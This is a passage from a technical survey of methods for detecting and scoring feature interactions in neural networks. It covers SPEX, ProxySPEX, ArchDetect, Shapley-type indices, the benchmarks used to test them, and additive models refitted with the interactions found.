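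Chen and his co-authors also found that the procedure can find different interactions in the same network. They ran it twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values for the $\gamma_T$, and compared the 100 strongest interactions from each run. Only 21% were the same. Both lists reproduce the network's outputs, so a reader cannot tell which one describes what the network computes.

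Chen and colleagues extract interactions from several networks trained for the same task and favour those that the networks share. They consider shared interactions more faithful, but that seems doubtful for any single network. An interaction that only one network has learned may be a mistake about the data and still be part of what that network computes. Agreement between networks is better evidence about the task than about any one network.

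*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that part of the pattern comes from the network. The researchers applied AND-OR extraction at different stages of training to three kinds of image classifier, with ten image patches as features, and to a BERT model, with words as features. Before training, most of the total interaction strength was at middle orders. A random function would look similar, since 252 of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features have order 5 and only ten have order 1. Training removed most of this noise and left mainly low-order interactions. When the researchers continued training until the networks overfitted, new interactions appeared, again mostly of middle order.

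If the extraction alone produced the low-order pattern, the pattern should have appeared in untrained networks too. The experiment therefore supports the view that training favours interactions of few features, but it doesn't show that the particular sets listed are correct.

### Weak interactions in mid-sized contexts

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues use "order" to mean the number of other features kept while measuring a pair's four-corner difference. Order here is the size of the context, not of the interaction. For each context size $m$, they average the four-corner difference over all contexts with exactly $m$ features.

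They found that pair interactions are strong in very small and very large contexts and weak in between. The pattern appeared in image classifiers, language models, networks for 3D point clouds and plain feedforward networks. They explain it by the variety of mid-sized contexts. With 20 features, a pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 18, but 48,620 of size 9. The training signals from so many contexts conflict, which makes an interaction that depends on them hard to learn.

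Averaging could also produce this pattern, because positive and negative differences cancel, and they cancel most at the sizes with the most contexts. If the masked outputs were independent random numbers, the typical average at size 9 would be about 220 times smaller than at size 0 or 18. But Deng and colleagues report that the pattern emerges during training, which suggests that averaging is not the whole explanation. They were also able to change the pattern by adding a term to the training objective. Networks pushed towards small contexts generalised better and were harder to fool, while those pushed towards large contexts fitted the training data better.

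ArchDetect uses only the smallest and largest contexts, where pair interactions seem to be strongest. The two search methods below instead rely on masks that keep each feature with probability one half, which mostly produce mid-sized contexts.

### The masked output as a Fourier sum

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for important sets without listing the candidates. Kang and colleagues write the masked output as a sum of terms that switch between plus and minus:

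$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

The term for $T$ has a plus sign if $S$ keeps an even number of the features in $T$, and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. This is a Fourier sum with these signs in place of waves. Each coefficient $F(T)$ is the average of $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$ over all masks $S$.

For the AND unit, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1, the coefficients are 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for each input and 1/4 for the pair. The squared coefficients for the inputs and the pair are each 1/16, which matches the variances that functional ANOVA gave earlier. When all masks are equally likely, $F(T)^2$ is the amount of the output variance due to $T$, so keeping the largest coefficients gives the highest reconstruction score for a given number of terms.

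Fourier coefficients also handle noise better than dividends do. A coefficient averages masked outputs, whereas a dividend adds them up at full weight. An earlier method by Kang and several of the same co-authors searched for dividends directly, but failed in practice because it amplified noise. Once SPEX has the coefficients, it can convert them into dividends with

$$d(T) = (-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S).$$

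Whether a function is sparse depends on the terms used to describe it. The table counts the nonzero terms, including any constant, for three functions of ten features.

| Function | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all ten are kept, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 1 if at least one is kept, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 if an even number is kept, otherwise −1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

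The Zhang group's evidence that only a few dividends are large is therefore not direct evidence that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. The two kinds of sparsity match best when interactions have low order, since an AND of three features needs only eight Fourier terms.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a few groups, called bins. Suppose there are three features, a, b and c, and we use only the four masks that keep no features, ab, ac or bc. In all four, the terms for {a} and {b,c} have the same sign, so we can recover only the sum $F(\{a\}) + F(\{b,c\})$. The other coefficients pair up in the same way, {b} with {a,c}, {c} with {a,b}, and the constant with {a,b,c}, so the four masked outputs give four sums of two coefficients each.

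If large coefficients are rare, most bins contain at most one. Suppose the bin for {a} and {b,c} has a large sum. To find out which set has the large coefficient, we flip a between on and off in every mask, which gives the masks a, b, c and abc. This reverses the sign of every term that contains a and leaves the others unchanged. If the sum keeps its sign, the large coefficient belongs to {b,c}.

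SPEX switches groups of features at once, choosing the groups with a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in messages. For 100 features this takes 40 rounds, whereas switching each feature in turn would take 100. In each round the bin's sign either stays the same or reverses, and the sequence of 40 signs identifies the set of features. In the standard settings, this works as long as the features in the set and the signs reversed by noise total at most five. A more elaborate decoder, which gives less weight to doubtful signs, can sometimes correct more errors.

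Two large coefficients may still share a bin. SPEX therefore repeats the process with three random groupings, since sets that share a bin in one grouping will probably fall in different bins in another. When SPEX identifies a set, it estimates the set's coefficient by correcting the signs and averaging over the rounds, then subtracts that coefficient from the set's bin in each grouping. A bin that held two large coefficients may now hold only one, which SPEX can decode on the next pass. SPEX stops when it can't identify another set in any bin.

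With 256 bins, 100 features require 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 masked outputs, where 41 counts the original masks and the 40 rounds. With 64 bins, the number is 7,872. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual number as about 20,000 model calls for 100 features and interactions up to order 5. This is far fewer than 75 million, but it can still be too many to be practical for a large language model.

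### How much of the output SPEX reconstructs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering data sets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama 3.2 3B. DROP requires counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several articles. For the questions, they measured how likely the model was to give its original answer when parts of the input were masked. The table shows reconstruction scores on random masks. "Too slow" means they could not feasibly run the other interaction methods.

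| Data | Length | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow |
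| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

On short texts, Faith-Banzhaf sometimes does slightly better than SPEX, but SPEX has the advantage of still working at around 1,000 features. The paper's main reported gain, up to 20%, is over single-feature methods on long inputs, where SPEX improves the reconstruction score by 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the data and the length.

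The scores also limit the claim of sparsity. In DROP texts of 256 to 511 words, SPEX found 57 coefficients on average, and these explained less than half of the variance. Either the model has many more interactions than SPEX can find, or SPEX missed some large ones. In the longest film reviews, SPEX kept only 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words, so most words had no term of their own.

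Some of the interactions make sense to a reader. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest interaction of order 3 contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another example, a puzzle describes a runaway trolley heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people.

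Random masks can also miss an interaction completely. The network from the earlier example, which responds only when 20 features are all present, would respond to about one random mask in a million. With 20,000 masks, SPEX would most likely get a constant output and report no interactions.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX reduces the number of model calls by using a pattern in the coefficients that SPEX finds. When a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues measured this on 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They listed the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also on the list.

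Decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind. A tree predicts the masked output through a series of tests such as "is word 7 kept?", and each test splits the groups that earlier tests created. If $x_1$ matters by itself, a tree can split on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$ where $x_1$ is present, which captures the effect of $x_2$ in that case. ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it.

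The method first collects the model's outputs for random masks, for example 1,300 to 5,300 of them for 100 features. It fits the trees to these outputs and then reads the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. At a question about feature $i$, let $L$ be the coefficients of the branch where $i$ is masked and $R$ those of the branch where it is kept. For any set $T$ of other features, the combined tree has

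$$F(T) = \frac{L(T)+R(T)}{2}, \qquad F(T\cup\{i\}) = \frac{L(T)-R(T)}{2}.$$

A tree for the AND unit can split on $x_1$ and then, if $x_1$ is kept, on $x_2$. In the branch where $x_1$ is kept, the constant is 1/2 and the coefficient of $x_2$ is −1/2. The other branch is always 0. Combining the two branches gives 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for each input and 1/4 for the pair, as before. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from different trees, keeps the largest (about 200 in these experiments), and can refit their values to the model's outputs.

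Butler and his co-authors tested the method on film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and image captions. It matched SPEX's reconstruction scores with about a tenth as many model calls, and its scores were on average 15% to 25% better than a linear model's without interactions. It ran only about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, the larger image-and-text model, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

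Features can also be components of the model itself. The researchers treated 96 attention heads, which move information between words, in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as features. The masked output was the model's accuracy on history questions when only some of these heads were active. Heads chosen with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on new questions than heads chosen with a linear model. Interactions within a layer were stronger in deeper layers.

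### Why the hierarchy is an empirical finding

The non-additive definition does not guarantee the hierarchy that ProxySPEX needs. Under this definition, every subset of two or more inputs from an interaction also interacts, but only for some input values, and the subset's Fourier coefficient can still be zero. Take a network that outputs 1 when an even number of five features is kept and −1 otherwise. Every pair interacts, with a four-corner difference of 4 or −4 depending on the context. These values cancel on average, so the only nonzero coefficient is that of all five features. The first four splits along a branch of a tree therefore do not improve its prediction, and only the fifth does. In a simulation by Butler and colleagues with ten random interactions of order 5 and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly, as this example would suggest.

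The choice of Fourier terms also creates some of the hierarchy. An AND of three features has only one nonzero dividend, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/8, so a network that computed only this AND would look perfectly hierarchical. The high rates that Butler and colleagues observed are a good reason to fit trees to the masked outputs, but they do not show that the network builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

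## How interaction scores are tested

Nobody has a list of the true interactions in a large trained network, so researchers test scoring methods indirectly. They write a function with known interactions, train a network on a task whose rules they know, compare the scores with human labels, or check whether the scores predict the network's outputs for new masks. These tests measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another. ProxySPEX, for example, can predict many masked outputs without showing how the network combines its inputs.

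### Planted interactions

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 features, with every feature set to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. The first function is a sum of pairwise products and main effects. The other three each contain two rules, which output 1 if certain features all have the required values and −1 otherwise. One rule is the same in all three functions and requires 20 features to have their actual (input) values. The column headings in the table describe the other rule, and the entries are AUCs.

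| Method | Products of pairs | 20 actual values | 20 baseline values | 2 actual values, 1 baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ArchDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tsang and his co-authors acknowledge that they designed the last three functions around ArchDetect's two contexts. ArchDetect detects a rule about 20 actual values when it keeps all the other features, and a rule about 20 baseline values when it masks them. Two contexts are also enough to reveal all three pairs in the small mixed rule. But ArchDetect would miss four of the six pairs in a rule that required two actual and two baseline values. The perfect scores therefore show that ArchDetect works when its assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds in real networks.

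The low scores of the other methods are also hard to interpret. The exact Shapley interaction index gives each pair in a 20-way AND 1/19 of the AND's dividend and gives unrelated pairs nothing, so it would rank the pairs in the second function perfectly. Computing it exactly for an arbitrary function of 40 features requires about a trillion of the function's outputs, so the 0.50 is probably due to a poor estimate rather than a flaw in the index. NID needs a network that has learned the function. If the training inputs are random, a 20-way rule applies to about one in a million of them, so the network has almost no examples of the rule to learn from.

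Tsang and colleagues also used BERT and an image classifier to test whether ArchDetect's two contexts are enough. The two contexts gave quite different lists of top pairs, so each adds information, while adding random contexts changed the combined list much less. This is only weak evidence that other contexts don't matter, because a random context rarely reveals an interaction that needs a particular combination of many features.

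### Did the older rankings hold?

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compared more methods on twelve functions, including the ten from the original tests of NID. The paper's method, LENS, ranks pairs by the numerator of the H-statistic, then keeps only those whose pattern reappears in a second model trained on separate data. The table shows recall, the share of true pairs that a method ranks in its top 15.

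| Method | Model | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | Boosted trees | 0.88 |
| H-statistic | Boosted trees | 0.48 |
| LENS | Neural network | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 |
| Archipelago | Reference implementation | 0.77 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference implementation | 0.56 |

Archipelago still finds more true pairs than NID, but its results are no longer perfect. Average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account, is nearly equal for the two, at 0.63 for Archipelago and 0.62 for NID. Integrated Hessians, which Tsang and colleagues could not apply to the functions with rules, does much better than either. This network was a favourable case for that method because the network used SoftPlus and needed no smoothing. The comparison with Archipelago and Faith-Shap is less direct, because their results come from separate reference implementations,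 while the other methods in the table scored the same fitted models as LENS.

Gao and Sun also found problems in the list of correct answers for the ten functions. The list includes any two features that appear in the same term, however weak their interaction. Of the 104 "true" pairs, 40 have an interaction smaller than 2% of the function's spread. Two of these 40 have no interaction at all over the range of inputs used, just as $|x_1+x_2|$ is a plain sum when neither input is negative. With a neural network, LENS returned no false pairs and found only 66% of the 104 pairs, but it found all 64 stronger ones. LENS also uses 2% as its cutoff, so this result favors it. Still, a method's score on this suite clearly depends on whether negligible interactions count.

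### The function and the fitted model

When an interaction score disagrees with the known function that generated the data, the scoring method may be wrong, or the model may have learned the function incorrectly. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates these cases by testing each method first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy data from it. The tests used eight features, few enough to compute n-Shapley values from all 256 subsets. Each test checked as many top-ranked pairs as there were true pairs. All of them were correct on the true functions, and 94% to 95% were correct on the fitted models. The errors on fitted models could come from the scores or from interactions that the models had wrongly learned.

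The H-statistic was also perfect on the true functions, but its precision fell to 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on a neural network. Gao and Sun's results suggest that the drop comes from pairs of irrelevant features, which have no joint effect in the true function but a tiny one in a fitted model. Dividing by the H-statistic's denominator can turn that tiny effect into a high score. Of the false pairs in its top 15, 88% consisted of two irrelevant features. LENS scored higher on the same boosted trees because it ranks pairs by the H-statistic's numerator alone.

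When features are correlated, a trained model can contain interactions that are absent from the function that generated the data. Gao and Sun planted one interaction, between $x_0$ and $x_1$, and added a noisy copy of each feature. The boosted trees learned to use the copies too. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS returned the true pair and two pairs that involved copies. Those two count as errors in the test, but they are real interactions in the fitted trees, and the second model reproduced them at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

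Ranking tests also don't show what an interaction does. Suppose two independent features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and masking replaces them with independent draws. One function outputs 1 if either feature exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When both do, its four-corner difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Another function outputs 1 only if both features exceed 0.5. When only the first does, its four-corner difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25. The scores match even though either feature is enough to produce a 1 in the first case, while the low feature stops the high one from having any effect in the second. Oh found that the size and sign of the scores never distinguished these cases. A rule that also used the effect of all the other features identified about three quarters of them.

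Interactions can also be planted in realistic data instead of an artificial function. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) builds test data from the answers of three language models given different personas. The data start with real main effects and no interactions. The researchers then shift the answers for chosen combinations of persona attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, by a known amount. A method that finds these shifts can work on realistic answers. But the planted interactions exist only in the edited data, so the test doesn't show that the method can recover what a language model computes.

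### Networks that follow a known rule

One way to ensure that a network computes the intended function is to build it by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides handcrafted networks with known behaviour for testing methods that score single features, but warns that performance on them may not carry over to real networks. Jumelet and Zuidema instead train a network until it makes no mistakes on a task with known rules, so they know what it has learned but not how its weights work.

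In each task, a network classifies strings of symbols by whether they follow a grammar. The researchers generated valid strings, corrupted some by changing a single symbol, and trained a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, to tell the valid strings from the corrupted ones. The LSTM had a single layer of 20 hidden units. Transformers gave similar results. Every network reached 100% accuracy on both its training strings and unseen test strings.

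A faithful score should then be high for symbols that the grammar links. Jumelet and Zuidema measure this with the Average Relative Rank:

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal I}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}.$$

Here $N$ is the length of the string, $\mathcal I$ is the set of linked pairs, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ is the rank of symbol $j$ among the interactions of symbol $i$, from 0 for the weakest to $N-1$ for the strongest. In a string of five symbols, two links with ranks 4 and 3 give (4/4 + 3/4)/2 = 0.875. Random interaction scores give about 0.5.

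In the first grammar, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest don't matter, so only those two interact. The table shows the results for three baselines. Group ablation compares the output with and without a pair.

| Method | Zero | Valid strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
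| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Even for such a simple rule, no method gets a perfect score with a zero baseline. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scores 0.93. Every method that uses a baseline can reach 1.00 when the baselines are strings, but Archipelago needs corrupted strings, while group ablation and Integrated Hessians need valid ones.

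The second grammar produces correctly nested strings of round and square brackets, where each opening bracket is linked to the one that closes it. One of the baselines switches each bracket between round and square, so masking the whole string gives another correctly nested string.

| Method | Zero | Other bracket type | Valid strings | Independent draws | Matching draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
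| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | – | – |

On the same network, the Shapley interaction index can range from near chance to perfect depending on the baseline. Changing a bracket's type works better than replacing it with zeros. Suppose the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. If we change both brackets of a matching pair and keep the others, the string stays valid, so the pair's four-corner difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If we change two brackets from different pairs, the string becomes invalid, and the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With zeros, the network receives symbols it never saw in training, and the grammar doesn't determine its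 output.

Matching draws come close to this result without special handling of brackets, which is a reason to prefer them to independent draws in this case. But they lowered the precision of Oh's own method in Oh's test with correlated features. They are also hard to produce for real text, because they require a good model of which words can fill a gap.

Archipelago doesn't exceed 0.55 on the brackets with any baseline, perhaps partly because the test ranks pairs by ArchAttribute's score for their merged group. That score includes main effects and doesn't measure the strength of an interaction. Every pair in a group also gets the same score, so many pairs tie if most of a string's brackets merge into one group. Jumelet and Zuidema write that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions. That seems too strong, since both reach 1.00 on the first grammar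 with a suitable baseline.

The test also assumes that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the grammar, but this doesn't follow for the brackets. A correctly nested string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type, and changing any single bracket makes these counts unequal. A network could therefore detect every corrupted string by counting, without learning how brackets nest. But a network that only counts would link the first bracket to the last as strongly as to the second, so it could hardly produce an ARR of 1.00. The perfect ARR scores are therefore good evidence that this network learned nesting.

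### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used a parser to link each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. They limited sentences to 14 words to compute the Shapley indices exactly. They left out Archipelago because its separate groups don't suit a tree in which several words can depend on the same one.

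| Method | Zero | Padding token | Independent single words | Independent joint draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

On English, the best score is 0.76, for group ablation with a padding token, the filler added to make a language model's input texts equally long. The baselines also rank differently than they did on brackets. For the Shapley indices, zero was the worst baseline on brackets but is the best on English. Group ablation with joint draws scored 0.94 on brackets but only 0.49, about chance, on English.

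Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem: a method that is faithful for a small network with known rules may not be faithful for a large language model. Their experiment can't show whether the methods got worse or RoBERTa relies less on these links than expected. A network need not use a parser's links to judge a sentence, and RoBERTa's judgements are far from perfect. Scores were also lower for longer sentences, where each word has more possible partners, and correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether RoBERTa judged a sentence acceptable. The bracket results can still rule out methods and baselines that fail on a simple rule, but they are a poor guide to which baseline to use on English.

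### Agreement with human labels

For large models, researchers often fall back on human judgement. Tsang and colleagues compared ArchAttribute's scores for phrases with people's ratings of the same phrases on a five-point scale from negative to positive. For images, they used human labels to test whether segments with high scores belonged to the object that the classifier predicted. Their word test, by contrast, measures agreement between two models, because it compares scores with the weights of a simple linear model trained on the same reviews. The table covers the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

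| Method | Words (correlation) | Phrases (correlation) | Image segments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.53 |

ArchAttribute does best on all three tests, but the phrase test favours it because people rate the total effect of a phrase, not just the interaction between its words. A correct interaction score can be positive for two negative words, such as "bad" and "awful", so a method that scores interactions correctly should do badly on this test.

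Agreement with people shows only that an explanation is plausible. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful explanation would highlight the water and score lower, because people labelled the boat. An explanation that always outlined the main object would score well for any classifier, even one that ignored the object.

Methods can rank differently when the test is based on the classifier's own behaviour. In the pixel-replacement test by Mehrotra and colleagues, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Archipelago on all four bird classifiers, with scores of 0.56 to 0.61 against 0.06 to 0.55. On general photographs, Archipelago scored higher for three of the four networks. The networks differ from those in the segment test, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they make Archipelago's lead on human labels a poor basis for calling it more faithful.

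### Predicting outputs for new masks

A reconstruction test needs no labels or known rules. Researchers fit the scores to the network's outputs on some masked versions of an input, then use them to predict its outputs on other masked versions. Accurate predictions show that the scores capture a pattern in how the network responds to that kind of masking, beyond the outputs they were fitted to. This makes the test the most direct of the four for a large network, but it has two weaknesses.

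An interaction found by masking inputs may exist only on masked inputs. For example, the inputs of the AND unit don't interact if both always lie between 0.5 and 1 in real data. But with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1, the masked output is 1 when both inputs are kept and 0 otherwise. An explanation that attributes the whole output to an interaction reconstructs every masked output exactly, yet it describes behaviour that no real input triggers. The same could happen when a language model is given a text with half its words blanked out, as in the tests of SPEX.

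The second weakness is that the score may barely depend on the unmasked input. Suppose a text has 20 words, and the network outputs 1 if the first word is present, plus 5 if all 20 are. An explanation that mentions only the first word has a reconstruction score of 0.9999 on random masks, because the masks almost never keep all 20 words. But on the unmasked text, it predicts 1 when the network outputs 6. A more informative test would also report the error on the unmasked text and on texts with only a few words removed.

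Mehrotra and colleagues chose their test partly because cruder ways of deleting pixels create unnatural images. Filling the gaps with estimates from nearby pixels reduces this problem, but the resulting images may still be unlike those the classifier would receive in practice.

Methods that first fit a simpler model to the original model's outputs on masked inputs add another source of error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) points out that even if ProxySPEX read the coefficients of its fitted trees exactly, it would return the trees' interactions, not those of the original model. An existing method for single features corrects this by computing the trees' scores exactly and then using samples to estimate the trees' error. The correction is harder for interactions because it needs an efficient way to extract them from the trees.

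### Exact values as the target

Some recent benchmarks use an index's exact values as the correct answers, instead of human labels or planted rules. *shapiq* (2024), a software library for Shapley interactions, includes test games from several applications. One uses an income data set whose 14 features have only 16,384 subsets, few enough to compute the exact values. The tests measure each estimate's squared error and how many of the five largest interactions it identifies.

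*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends this kind of test to more features. In a graph neural network with few layers, each node's result depends only on nearby nodes, so most groups of nodes can't interact, and computing the exact values requires far fewer model outputs. On molecules with 20 to 40 atoms, most sampling methods became substantially more accurate when they took into account which groups could interact.

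These benchmarks help explain why Shapley-type scores were at chance with 40 features in Archipelago's tests but nearly perfect with eight in Oh's, where they could be computed exactly. But the benchmarks don't establish which index to use. An estimator of Faith-Shap could have no error and still give b a score of −1 in the three-feature game, even though adding b never lowers the output.

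## Fitting a new additive model with the interactions found

Refitting turns a ranked list of interactions into a model that can make predictions. The user trains a network, ranks its interactions with one of the scores described so far, and fits an additive model without interactions to the original data labels. The user then adds interactions one at a time in ranked order, refitting the model each time, until its error on held-out validation data stops falling.

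The teacher is not used after the ranking. The data determine the shape of every curve and surface in the student and how many interactions it keeps.

### The cutoff model

Tsang and colleagues used this procedure to decide where to cut off NID's ranking of interactions. Their cutoff model has a small network for each feature and each interaction, and sums the networks' outputs. They added interactions until the model predicted the validation data as well as the teacher did, ignoring any interaction that was a subset of a larger one in the ranking.

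They then compared the teacher, the cutoff model, and the cutoff model without interactions on separate test data. The table shows how much of the gap between the teacher and the model without interactions closed when they added the interaction terms.

| Data | Features | Share of gap closed | Interactions added | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 99% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 99% | 12 | 4.7 |
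| Higgs boson | 30 | 98% | 11 | 4.0 |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 101% | 1 | 16 |

The shares are close to 100% partly by design, because the procedure stops when the student has caught up with the teacher. The number and order of the interactions are more informative. The housing model needs only two pairwise terms, and the first, longitude and latitude, can be drawn as a map. For letter recognition, the single term includes all 16 features, so it is another unrestricted network and does not simplify the model. The terms for the other two data sets have four or five features on average, too many to plot. The procedure therefore found a readable model for only one of the four data sets.

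### GLIDER and ParaACE

A different kind of model can also use the list of interactions. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, did this with GLIDER for models that predict whether a person will click on an online advertisement. Their teacher was the network AutoInt. For each of 1,000 cases, GLIDER records AutoInt's outputs on several thousand masked versions of the case, trains a small network to predict those outputs, and applies NID to the small network. It then counts how often each interaction appears across the cases.

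In one of the two data sets, Avazu, the user's internet address and the hour interacted in 525 of the 1,000 cases. The researchers estimate that any count above 71 is unlikely to arise by chance. They suggest that the address identifies users in different time zones, who click at different hours.

GLIDER gives each frequent interaction to the new model as an extra feature, with one category for each common combination of values. On the Criteo data set, this improved all four models that received AutoInt's interactions. The AUC of one of them, DeepFM, rose from 0.8079 to 0.8097, which is higher than AutoInt's own 0.8083. The gain is small, but researchers in this field consider an improvement of 0.001 worthwhile on Criteo. On the Avazu data set, no model gained more than 0.0003.

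AutoInt also improved on Criteo, to 0.8090, when the interactions found in it were added as features. It had apparently learned these interactions without fully using them. GLIDER's list of interactions is short and readable, but the models that use it are not, because the Criteo models have 17 to 22 million parameters.

ParaACE, from *Fast Generic Interaction Detection for Model Interpretability and Compression* (2022), treats the search for interactions as a multi-armed bandit problem, the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among many options. It spends most of its tests on the candidates that look most promising. The resulting student predicted 26% better than its teacher over various data sets and was less than a hundredth of the size.

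### Sparse Interaction Additive Networks

In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022), Enouen and Liu combine refitting with a search for larger interactions. They train an ordinary network and score sets of features with a version of Archipelago, averaged over the validation data. The search starts with single features and works upwards. It considers a larger set only if more than half of the sets made by removing one feature from it score above a threshold. For example, a triple needs at least two of its three pairs to score above the threshold. The student is a sum of small networks, one for each selected set.

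The table compares the ordinary network with students of different maximum order. Lower is better for errors and higher is better for AUC.

| Data | Teacher | Student without interactions | Student with pairs | Student up to order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing (error) | 0.374 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| California housing (error) | 0.283 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.272 |
| Appliance energy (error) | 0.945 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.801 |
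| Wine quality (error) | 0.495 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.484 |
| Song year (error) | 0.791 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.821 |
| Hospital deaths (AUC) | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Higgs boson (AUC) | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.802 |

The best student outperforms its teacher on five of the seven data sets. On appliance energy, the student without interactions outperforms both the teacher and every student with interactions. The teacher does better on song year and Higgs boson, the two largest data sets, and Enouen and Liu conclude that these contain important interactions of more than five features.

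For bike sharing, a surface for hour and working day plus a curve for temperature together explain 84% of the variance. The surface peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and shows steady demand through the afternoon on other days.

### Explainable Boosting Machines and FAST

The Explainable Boosting Machine, available in the InterpretML software package, developed from the additive model that Lou and colleagues proposed in 2013. The method starts with a flat curve for each feature, then adds many small trees to correct the curves. Each tree uses one feature to predict the residuals, the differences between the labels and the model's current predictions. The method sorts each feature's values into at most 256 bins, so the finished curves look like staircases. Once the curves stop improving, the method holds them fixed and fits surfaces for selected pairs of features to the remaining residuals.

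FAST is the default way to select the pairs. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by how much the best combination reduces the squared residuals.

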